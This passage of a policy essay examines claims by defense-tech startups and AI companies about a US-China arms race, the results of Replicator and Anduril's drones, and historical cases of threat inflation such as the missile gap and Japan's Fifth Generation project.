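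Most of Schwarz's evidence consists of texts, which show that officials and investors now talk alike but are less useful for explaining why. An official who had watched Ukraine run short of ammunition might also want drones within two years, without considering investors' interests. Schwarz also counts 604 mentions of China in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired while holding investments in military technology. This was a clear conflict of interest, but the count by itself means little, since a report on competition with China will name China often, whether or not it exaggerates the threat.

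Schwarz alternates between the two versions of the charge about the threat itself. Schwarz calls the idea of an imminent danger from China "potent but unsubstantiated" and the firms' claims about future war "wildly exaggerated". But Schwarz also says that some of what the firms promise might come true and that nobody can yet verify most of it, which makes it hard to know that the promises are wildly exaggerated.

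The evidence for doubting China's strength is also thin. Schwarz cites four short works, including a *Newsweek* opinion piece by Gordon Chang, whose 2001 book predicted China's collapse. Schwarz also notes that China spends much less on its military than the United States. But as Luckey pointed out, China can concentrate on Taiwan, so total spending is a poor guide to who would win there.

In the 2026 essay, Schwarz goes further and asks whether venture capital is itself a source of instability. Schwarz argues that companies and funds that profit from conflict will need more of it. Thiel has suggested in an interview that fifty years of peace and stability caused economic stagnation, though Schwarz acknowledges that many funds do not talk this way. The essay gives no example of a war that investors helped start. In Ukraine, its main case, investors arrived after Russia invaded. The claim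 that investors need more conflict also fits poorly with the earlier account of how funds profit, in which a plausible crisis is enough and investors can sell before any fighting begins.

### The AI race as a Western story

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the idea of an AI arms race between the United States and China is now used to justify industrial policy that benefits technology companies. Khlaaf says it also helps them "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications" and win government favors with unsubstantiated promises.

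Khlaaf said this in a brief comment to a journalist and gave no examples, but other critics have collected some. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes what the big AI companies told the Trump administration when it was preparing its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) found more than thirty mentions of China in OpenAI's submission. OpenAI cited China in support of every policy it proposed, including looser copyright limits on the material companies use to train AI. The threat from China may be real and still have little to do with these requests, as with the education bill after Sputnik.

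These texts show companies using the argument, but they don't show that it worked. They also don't show that anyone in the Pentagon skipped a safety test because of it, which is Khlaaf's most serious allegation. Transformer's article deals more directly with the startups, setting Alexandr Wang's warnings to Congress about Chinese AI spending beside Scale AI's military contracts. But the $249 million agreement it mentions dates from 2022, before Wang gave that testimony in 2023.

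Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites it as a reason to stop selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. A critic can take this as proof that the race can be used to justify anything, but it also means that invoking the race cannot by itself explain which favors the government grants. And a rule that delays American companies might help a Chinese rival, so each rule should be examined separately. The AI Now Institute seems to accept something like this weaker version of the critics' charge, since it launched a series of essays on China and technology to separate "legitimate concerns from ungrounded bluster".

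Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, defends the strong version, but about a narrower claim, the race narrative. According to this narrative, the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the full range of mental tasks, or a superintelligence that would surpass them, and whoever succeeds first will dominate the world permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as calling this narrative "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the reasoning that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, while the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same argument in *China isn't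 racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Others at Cambridge have joined the criticism with *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy.

One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, drawing on their joint research and on interviews with China specialists. The specialists say the Chinese government treats AI much like electricity, as something to spread through the economy. The article's most damaging story, reported by *The New Yorker*, is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

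Few cases come so close to a manufactured threat, because OpenAI made a specific claim while asking for money and an official later dismissed the claim. But this is one official's judgment of one company, and OpenAI was not selling weapons. Even by the article's account, some people who tell the story are "true believers".

The story also has origins outside private companies. Transformer dates American fears to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (2025), a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, found that government actors and policy commentators were largely driving the cold-war framing because they saw AI as central to national security. The review also records critics' complaint that the framing exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests. Ó hÉigeartaigh's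 phrase "US-associated actors" could include officials, so it supports the view that the race narrative is mostly American, but not the claim that companies created it to sell things.

Many of these critics want Washington and Beijing to cooperate on controlling advanced AI, a policy that is easier to argue for if China isn't racing. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The same foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at two research institutes that the article lists among the influences on the Biden administration's policy of containing Chinese AI. Because the foundation has supported people on both sides of the argument, its funding is weak evidence about who is right.

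Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about AGI, most of Anduril's case still stands, because it rests on the Chinese shipyards and missiles in Brose's testimony. The finding weakens Wang's "AI war" argument more. It might also go out of date. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. American companies would then have helped create the competitor they described.

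## A third view: the threat is real, but the products and terms on offer do not answer it

Some analysts agree with the firms that the American arsenal is too small and grows too slowly, but would not buy the firms' products on the terms offered. Several worked on the Pentagon's buying reforms under President Biden, so they are hard to dismiss as opponents of military spending. Some of them distrust the looser rules the founders want, while others also want looser rules but think the most urgent purchases are simple, cheap weapons that many companies could build.

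### The case against the founders' terms

Margaret Mullins advised the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, from 2023 to 2025. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026), she agrees with the founders that the Pentagon buys badly and that the country could not produce essential weapons fast enough in a crisis, but she rejects their explanation of why.

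Sankar blames the Pentagon dinner of 1993 for the defense industry's decline, but Mullins replies that the decline had already begun. She cites a study that found the number of suppliers in defense subsectors fell 67 percent between 1982 and 1987. Chrysler, one of Sankar's examples, had largely left the business by 1990, three years before the dinner, as had Ford and IBM, because they expected better profits from cars and computers.

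Mullins also argues that Washington has already tried what the founders propose. Laws passed in 1994 and 1996 cut military-specific requirements and made commercial products the default. Over the same decade the government halved its acquisition workforce, so fewer officials had to manage more complicated contracts. Between 2001 and 2020, contract spending grew about twice as fast as the staff who oversaw it.

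This history shows that deregulation was not enough. It is weaker evidence that deregulation did harm, because the government cut rules and staff at the same time. The founders could answer that looser rules would work if the Pentagon had enough competent buyers. Mullins, who wants the Pentagon to hire more acquisition officers, engineers and product managers, would agree that it needs such buyers, but not that looser rules would then work.

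She is also skeptical of the firms' promise to carry the financial risk themselves. When the Pentagon has used fixed-price contracts for unproven technology, she writes, costs have risen sharply, projects have run late and the government has remained responsible for the risk. She expects venture funds to steer companies toward products that civilians will also buy, such as Palantir's software. Anduril is an exception so far, since it put its own money into a fighter jet that only a military would want.

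Mullins would rather pay suppliers to keep spare capacity for a crisis and put more money into public arsenals and shipyards. Her plan deals with ships and munitions, which software alone won't produce. But building up shipyards and training buyers takes years, so the plan offers little for a war that might come in 2027 or 2028.

### The case for cheap weapons within two years

*Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations report, plans for that shorter deadline. It argues that the United States cannot build enough expensive missiles, ships and aircraft within two years, and that the war with Iran has worsened the shortage by using up interceptors and precision munitions. It proposes filling the gap with "precise mass", meaning drones, sensors and simple cruise missiles that are cheap to make and that commanders can accept losing.

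Much of this resembles what Brose argues. The report calls for a high-low mix of weapons, and for selected systems it would put the delivery schedule ahead of cost and quality. It predicts that some purchases will fail and acknowledges that haste could bring waste, fraud and poor workmanship, so it would limit the exemptions to particular weapons and a fixed period.

They differ from the startups over who should build the weapons. They want open competition and write that "speed is not a justification for secrecy". They also suggest that the Pentagon could split orders for a proven drone among several manufacturers. One of their models is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that many American yards built to a common design during the Second World War. The military would get its drones, but no single startup would control the market, and investors are paying for the chance that one will.

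They also recommend multiyear contracts for the primes' established munitions and air defenses, so that manufacturers can hire workers and expand factories without fearing that orders will stop. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already urged multiyear contracts for precision munitions and continued purchases of the Navy's Mk-48 torpedo and SM-6 missile (CNAS 2023).

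In 2025 Congress provided at least $7.7 billion to expand production of cheap, precise weapons. By August 2026 the Pentagon still had more than 90 percent of it unspent, so a lack of money was not the immediate obstacle. Doshi and colleagues partly blame a government shutdown and arguments within the executive branch, neither of which has much to do with the contracting rules the founders complain about.

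The report comes partly from insiders. Its study group included representatives of Anduril and the drone-boat maker Saronic, as well as several investors, though the authors alone are responsible for the conclusions. One author, Michael Horowitz, had promoted precise mass for years and helped plan the Pentagon's first big attempt to buy it.

### What Replicator delivered

That attempt was Replicator, which Hicks announced on August 28, 2023. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, by August 2025. The systems had to be "attritable", or cheap enough to lose. In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), an insiders' history, Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. Contracts went to more than 30 companies, three-quarters of them outside the traditional defense industry.

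The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists the drones the Pentagon has confirmed. They include Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X, and AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a flying munition that can loiter before diving onto a target.

By the deadline the military had apparently received hundreds of systems, not thousands. That figure comes from T.S. Allen, who directed the program until the summer of 2025. He also suggested that there were "thousands more on contract" (DefenseScoop, 2025). Allen thought the program was on track when he left, and the headline of Maher (2025) attributes the words "mission accomplished" to him. The exact count is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Hicks and Sherman, who had reason to announce a success, write that they cannot say whether the program met its goal on time.

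Congress caused some of the trouble by passing the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passing a regular one for 2025. This supports the founders' complaint that Washington's budgeting is too slow for new weapons. But Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the systems also had glitches and were hard to integrate. The best-documented deliveries came from an older company, AeroVironment, founded in 1971. According to Aviation Today (2025), a Pentagon official told a conference in August 2025 that the company had delivered "hundreds" of Switchblades.

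Replicator's defenders say its real achievement was teaching the Pentagon to buy faster. The program that followed, Drone Dominance, is more ambitious. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, with the price per drone falling from $5,000 to $2,300.

Drone Dominance costs $1 billion, the same sum that was supposed to buy a few thousand systems under Replicator. The money now buys far more drones, mostly because the Pentagon is buying a different kind. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said that the program concentrates on the smallest class of drone, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, while a separate Pentagon group handles larger attack drones. The order therefore consists of the drones least able to cross the Pacific. The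 Congressional Research Service had also asked whether Replicator's systems could fly far enough and cope with the region's weather.

### Startup drones in Ukraine and in tests

Most small drones from American startups failed in combat in Ukraine, where they were supposed to prove themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis published by 2024 and quoted by the Quincy Institute. Ukrainians and former US officials described the drones as expensive, glitchy and hard to repair. Ukraine built its own instead. Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister, said in November 2024 that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front that year were Ukrainian-made, according to Reuters. A simple quadcopter counts as much as a long-range aircraft in that figure, so it shows who supplied most of the drones but is little evidence of how well any one American drone flew.

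Anduril sent about 100 of its Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because they often lost contact under Russian jamming and could not strike their targets. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. In March 2025, Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more Altius drones to Ukraine's navy (DroneXL, 2025).

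Anduril also had a run of failures in American tests and exercises in 2025:

- In January a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, fell during Army training in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed it.
- In May more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software shut themselves down during a Navy exercise off California.
- In August a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Anduril's Fury fighter on the ground. The same month another drone crashed during a test in Oregon and started a fire.
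- In November two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, one of them fell 8,000 feet.

The company did not deny the pattern. The Wall Street Journal (2025) headlined its report "We do fail … a lot." A company spokesperson told Reuters that the cases it had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that failures were a natural and intentional part of testing.

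That is a reasonable defense of a prototype, but a weaker one of the Altius, which Anduril had sent to a war two years before the crashes in Florida. Still, two crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Anduril replied that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but it did not give details of how those flights went.

Semafor reported that Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, had wondered aloud in 2025 whether Anduril was "a real company" or made only "toys".

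### The Iran war and the Air Force's choice

In 2026 the American military used the LUCAS, a cheap long-range attack drone, against Iran. It costs $35,000, flies about 2,000 kilometers and carries 50 to 150 kilograms. SpektreWorks made the first ones, copying the basic design of Iran's Shahed-136. This supports Brose's claim that cheap weapons matter, but gives less support to Anduril's claim that it should build them. The military had only small numbers of the drone to use, but Doshi and colleagues consider the design proven and want large orders immediately.

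During the war, American forces also ran down their stocks of interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. Cheap attack drones, which are built to dive onto targets on the ground, can't replace them. In a news clip in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Missile Shortage, With Michael Horowitz*, a US military official said that Washington had paused arms sales to Taiwan because of worries about ammunition. If so, a shortage of established weapons was already affecting Taiwan, which the startups say they want to protect.

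The Fury is Anduril's best answer to its critics. In June 2026, ten months after the engine damage, the Air Force chose it for production under the name FQ-44. Air Force officials had seen test results that outsiders had not, so their decision is better evidence about the aircraft than a list of mishaps. It doesn't show how the FQ-44 would perform against Chinese air defenses, which no test can fully imitate.

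The FQ-44 is also very different from the drones that made Ukraine famous. When the program was at the prototype stage, the Air Force expected each aircraft to cost $25 million to $30 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*. The price of one would buy 700 to 850 LUCAS drones. That comparison favors the LUCAS because it flies one way, while an FQ-44 is meant to come back. But Doshi and colleagues do not expect the Air Force to begin fielding its drone wingmen until 2029, too late for the two-year window that worries them.

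### Why Taiwan is a harder test

Small drones proved effective along a land front in Ukraine, where pilots often sit within 20 kilometers of their targets. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point. Taiwanese troops could use short-range drones against landing craft near the beaches, but American forces would start much farther away. Guam, the main American base on US soil in the region, is roughly 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan, too far for the LUCAS attack drone. Okinawa is close enough, but launching from there would require Japan's consent and would make the launch sites targets for Chinese missiles.

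Distance makes the targets harder to hit. Much of a war over Taiwan would consist of finding and sinking moving ships. A Shahed-type propeller drone flies at under 200 kilometers an hour, so it needs more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometers. A ship moving at 30 kilometers an hour can travel 150 kilometers in that time. The drone must either find the ship itself, which takes better and more expensive sensors, or receive updates on its position by radio.

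China would try to jam those updates. The Altius had this problem in Ukraine, and Doshi and colleagues warn that electronic warfare could even make GPS-guided bombs, one of the few weapons the United States has in abundance, difficult to use around Taiwan. Replicator's second round of purchases included software to keep drones communicating and working together despite jamming. If that software works, it may be more useful than additional drones, and companies like Anduril have their strongest claim to be useful in solving this problem.

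A drone that reaches a ship still has to do enough damage. The LUCAS drone carries at most 150 kilograms, while the warhead of the LRASM, the American military's long-range anti-ship missile, weighs about 450. Planners can't assume that a drone that can wreck a tank can also sink a warship, though several cheap drones might cripple a transport ship or use up its escorts' defensive missiles.

Resupply may be the biggest difference. Ukraine has received weapons by road and rail from Poland throughout the war. Taiwan is an island that China could blockade, so its defenders might have to fight with whatever they had on the first day. Sankar's preference for production over stockpiles fits Ukraine, but the stockpile matters more for Taiwan, because factories in Ohio would not help its troops if ships could not reach them. American forces in Japan and on Guam could still receive new weapons, though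 they would have to bring them in under attack.

Cheap weapons could still be useful in the Pacific. But before a war starts, the United States and Taiwan would need to have in place the larger, longer-range drones that Brose wants. The Pentagon would have to buy and store many of them soon, whichever company makes them.

### More investors than orders

Investors have backed defense startups before their products have proved themselves. Garfinkle (2026), in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, reports that venture capitalists put a record $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion in the same quarter two years earlier. Some young companies raise money at valuations of 17 to 50 times their revenue. Shield AI, valued at $12.7 billion, was among the firms that still had no program of record, a lasting line in the Pentagon's budget. Even Anduril's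 chief executive, Brian Schimpf, sees "a bit of a bubble".

Schimpf has little to lose by saying that investors are overpaying for other defense startups, because his own company has already raised billions. But an analyst at PitchBook, which tracks private investment, also told Garfinkle that drones and battlefield AI looked especially crowded. High valuations are not evidence that the products work, for example that a drone can resist jamming.

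A bubble could help the Pentagon for a while, because investors would pay for dozens of competing designs and the military could choose among them. But when the money runs out, a unit that has trained on a startup's drones may find that nobody is left to update the software or make spare parts. A larger company might buy the failed startup, and Mullins counts nine acquisitions by Anduril since 2017. The new firms could then become as concentrated as the old ones they complain about.

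### Checking a maker's claims after a war

The Quincy Institute sees the startups' promises as the latest in a series of promises about "miracle weapons". During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon built an "electronic battlefield" of sensors and communications to find enemy fighters in the jungle. General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, thought it might change war as much as the helicopter or the tank had. The North Vietnamese fooled it with decoys and fake bridges, and the United States lost the war. Drones later killed many militants in Afghanistan but did not defeat the Taliban.

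These cases illustrate that enemies adapt and that a clever weapon does not make up for a bad strategy. But they leave out radar, satellite navigation and nuclear submarines, all of which changed war a great deal. Judging a new weapon requires comparing what its maker promised with what it did, and the 1991 Gulf War is an unusually good case for that comparison.

After that war the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about the bombing of Iraq. Texas Instruments had advertised its most advanced laser-guided bomb system with the phrase "one target, one bomb". *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the declassified version of GAO's findings, reports that aircraft dropped at least two of these bombs on each of 20 sampled targets, with an average of four and a maximum of ten.

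The sample of 20 targets tests the slogan more directly than the other GAO figure, which critics usually quote: on average, aircraft dropped 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target they destroyed. Eleven tons is about eleven large laser-guided bombs, which makes the slogan look absurd. But the average is a poor measure of accuracy because several kinds of aircraft often bombed the same target before anyone had assessed the damage. Some of those bombs may have fallen on targets already destroyed. The sample is also affected by this problem.

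GAO also examined the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft. The Pentagon said 80 percent of the bombs the aircraft dropped had hit their targets, and Lockheed, its maker, called that accuracy unprecedented. But the F-117 released its bombs on only 75 percent of planned strikes, so the rate per planned strike was 60 percent. About a third of the reported hits also lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. Excluding those lowers the rate to about 40 percent. GAO's own range was 41 to 60 percent.

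The Air Force's supporters were furious. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* accused the auditors of creating the impression that stealth aircraft and guided munitions had performed no better than older, cheaper systems. GAO had in fact called the F-117's hit rate highly effective, and it found that pilots needed fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones to hit small targets. The weapons were very good, although their makers had exaggerated their performance.

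The correction came too late to affect some of the decisions based on those claims. In 1993 the Pentagon cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in the Gulf when deciding which weapons to buy, and GAO did not finish its audit until 1996. GAO needed classified strike records, and even with them it could find wartime damage assessments for only 357 of 862 strategic targets. A similar audit of the drones used against Iran would have to establish how many the military launched, how many reached their targets and how many of those did the damage their makers had promised.

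## What the missile gap and later alarms show

Once archives open, historians can compare old warnings about an enemy with what the enemy actually had. The best-documented case is the missile gap, the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The CIA has since released the secret estimates behind that belief, along with its own review of what went wrong.

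### From 500 missiles to four

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik. That December, in *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957), the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets would have their first ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 500 in another two years, or three at most. Over the next four years the agencies cut their estimate to almost nothing.

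| Date of estimate | Soviet force | Dissents |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | None on the number |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 | Army and Navy lower; Air Force higher from 1962 on |
| August 1960 | No agreed figure for mid-1961 | Air Force about 200; Army and Navy about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 | Air Force at least 120; Army and Navy "a few" |
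| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers ready at that time | Air Force higher |
| Later count | 4 launchers in mid-1961 | |

The first drop is smaller than it looks, because the 1957 figure counts missiles and the later ones count launchers. The analysts had assumed that 500 missiles would share 250 launchers. The error was still enormous, and it mattered militarily. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961), analysts calculated that about 100 launchers would give Moscow a moderate chance of severely damaging the bases of America's nuclear bombers in one surprise salvo, a chance it did not have with four.

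The CIA estimate said that its figure of 500 missiles was chosen "arbitrarily", to work out whether the Soviet economy could afford a large missile force. It concluded that the economy could, at a cost of between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion. The CIA had no evidence that Moscow was planning such a program and no direct evidence of mass production or launch sites. But the estimate's conclusions, which also circulated without these caveats, defined a "substantial" force as 500 missiles and predicted that Moscow would seek one as fast as possible. A busy reader could easily mistake the illustrative figure for a forecast.

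### The bomber gap

The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. Its analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory, partly from captured German photographs, and assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that output would keep rising and that a second factory would follow. The official estimate in 1956 was that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

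The analysts also reasoned backwards from what they believed Moscow wanted, which was the ability to destroy the most important targets in the United States. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers for this, so 500 seemed a sensible estimate.

CIA economists found the mistake by reading the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

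Sputnik ended the argument in 1957. The estimators dropped their bomber forecast, but they could still believe that Moscow wanted a huge force aimed at America, now made up of missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence in effect kept the figure of 500 and applied it to ICBMs instead of bombers. The 1957 estimate gives no source for its number, so it neither confirms nor contradicts this account.

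### Why the missile estimates were wrong

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who had worked on Soviet missiles during the missile gap controversy, reviewed the episode for the agency's leadership. His review is in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970). Stoertz mainly blames thin evidence. American agencies could follow Soviet missile tests but could not see into the factories or search most of the country for launch sites.

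In Soviet ICBM tests up to mid-1960, about 80 percent of the missiles that left the ground performed reliably, so analysts assumed that the Soviets would soon deploy them in large numbers. But the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was a better space rocket than weapon. It was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas and depended on railway lines, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that some time in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model, a decision the test data did not reveal.

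The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hid his country's shortage of missiles by boasting. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

Analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. In a briefing he drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who headed the board that oversaw the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". But Pentagon planners needed figures, and the missile seemed too dangerous to leave out. The analysts supplemented this evidence with what they knew of Soviet industry and what they believed about Soviet aims.

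They also reasoned, in Stoertz's account, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not prove a lack of deployment. That was fair, since American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, but it meant that an unsuccessful search could do little to lower the estimate. An analyst at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, recalls in the agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that a review by several agencies found only one operational ICBM site in April 1960, the test range. The official estimate that August still allowed for as many as 200 launchers a year later.

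By June 1961 the armed services were drawing opposite conclusions from the same lack of evidence. The Army and Navy argued that the SS-6 was so large, and its launch sites so elaborate, that the United States would have noticed a big program. The Air Force attributed the lack of evidence to Soviet secrecy. It listed about twenty suspected areas in addition to six it thought well supported, and argued that if some proved to be mistakes, others would "undoubtedly" take their place. No search could have refuted that argument, which is close to the circular reasoning Kaufmann found in the case for invading Iraq.

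Better evidence settled the matter within months. In August 1960 an American satellite took more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than U-2 spy planes had in all 24 of their flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961 satellites had photographed enough territory to show that most of the suspected missile sites were empty or barely begun.

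Stoertz was reviewing his own agency's work and said little about money. Kaplan gives much more weight to the Air Force's budget. The two explanations are compatible, because thin evidence let the services disagree so widely, and their budgets help explain which side each took.

### Who pushed the numbers up, and who resisted

A large Soviet missile force was the best argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would control. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, went further than the Air Force itself, giving briefings about Soviet missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy had a reason to give low numbers because they competed with the Air Force for money, but their estimates were the closest to the truth.

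Some people repeated inflated figures without knowing they were inflated. RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint intelligence estimates after 1958 and relied on the Air Force's own. To test their conclusions against a cautious assumption, its analysts supposed that the Soviets would attack with 150 or 250 missiles, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50. The RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter warned in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959 that a surprise attack might destroy America's ability to strike back, and the article persuaded much of the foreign-policy establishment.

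The most direct link to a contractor was through Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who was preparing to run for president. His former assistant, Thomas Lanphier, had become an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. In August 1958 the two visited Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, and Lanphier told him that the CIA's staff, who had counted six Soviet ICBM tests, were undercounting. A committee looked for more tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles in their count.

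Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction, though. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so a country that had carried out only six could hardly be about to deploy a hundred. Lanphier concluded that there must have been more tests. The CIA slowly concluded instead that its forecast was wrong. Convair's technical knowledge was useful, even though Lanphier drew the conclusion that suited the company.

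In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington complained that Dulles had "heavily underrated" Soviet missile development. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the president replied that lower-level officers saw only scraps of intelligence, many of them unreliable. He reminded Symington that the Soviets had built only a small fraction of the bombers predicted, and said the error had led to mistakes in American programs. An aide had traced that error for him, which made him hard to alarm again. But he could not explain his confidence in public, because it rested partly on secret U-2 flights.

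Eisenhower's own officials made it harder for him to argue that there was no missile gap. In 1959 his defense secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. The next January McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. This was a better basis for an estimate, but to the Democrats running the Senate hearings it looked as if the administration had changed the method to make the problem disappear.

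By then the gap was a public cause. Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general, asked in a magazine article, *The Growing Missile Gap* (1959), whether the Soviets would soon be able to attack without fearing retaliation. Time's *The Presidency Crossfire* reported that the columnist Joseph Alsop had called Eisenhower's budget restraint an "obsession" and a "mania". In September 1961 Alsop published the gist of the new, much lower estimate four days after the agencies completed it.

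John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The NSA analyst defends him as only reflecting the official estimates, which did still project a large Soviet force. But the estimates contained sharp dissents, and Eisenhower's government denied there was a gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* quotes Dulles's account of a briefing at which Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race and Dulles told him to ask the Pentagon.

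Kennedy won two increases in the defense budget within months of taking office, which together raised it by more than 15 percent, according to *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004). Fear of a missile gap faded only after October 1961, when his officials announced that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union.

Asked about a "munitions lobby" in June 1959, Eisenhower said that when companies advertised heavily for particular weapons, "something besides the strict military needs of this country" was influencing decisions (*The President's News Conference*). The record supports his suspicion of contractors more on the selling of weapons than on the estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force had produced the inflated estimates before Lanphier went to see Dulles, and Lanphier failed to get them increased. Other industry experts helped lower them. In August 1959,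 a panel that included Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft told the CIA that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and in September 1961 a later Hyland panel estimated that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In the early 1980s the alarm was about economic competition from Japan, an ally. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The following year Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan might take over the computer industry, and they called for a national effort in response. Feigenbaum believed in the technology and also stood to gain from it, because he had co-founded two companies that sold AI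 software.

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the military a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. Its managers had their own reasons for wanting the program, but fear of Japan made it easier to sell to Congress.

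The Japanese project cost around $400 million and ended in 1992 without a commercial success. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that its specialized machines had little advantage. DARPA had already given up on its driverless vehicle, which was slow and prone to errors caused by shadows. The American program did pay for useful research on parallel computers, speech recognition and computer vision, so it was partly worthwhile even though the threat used to justify it was exaggerated.

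Japanese officials openly published their goals and invited foreign researchers to visit. The alarmed Americans mistook an ambitious plan for a likely result. It would be easy to make the same mistake about China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the fear of Japanese industry had some basis, because Japanese companies took most of the world market for memory chips from American ones during the same decade.

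### Warnings that came too late or too low

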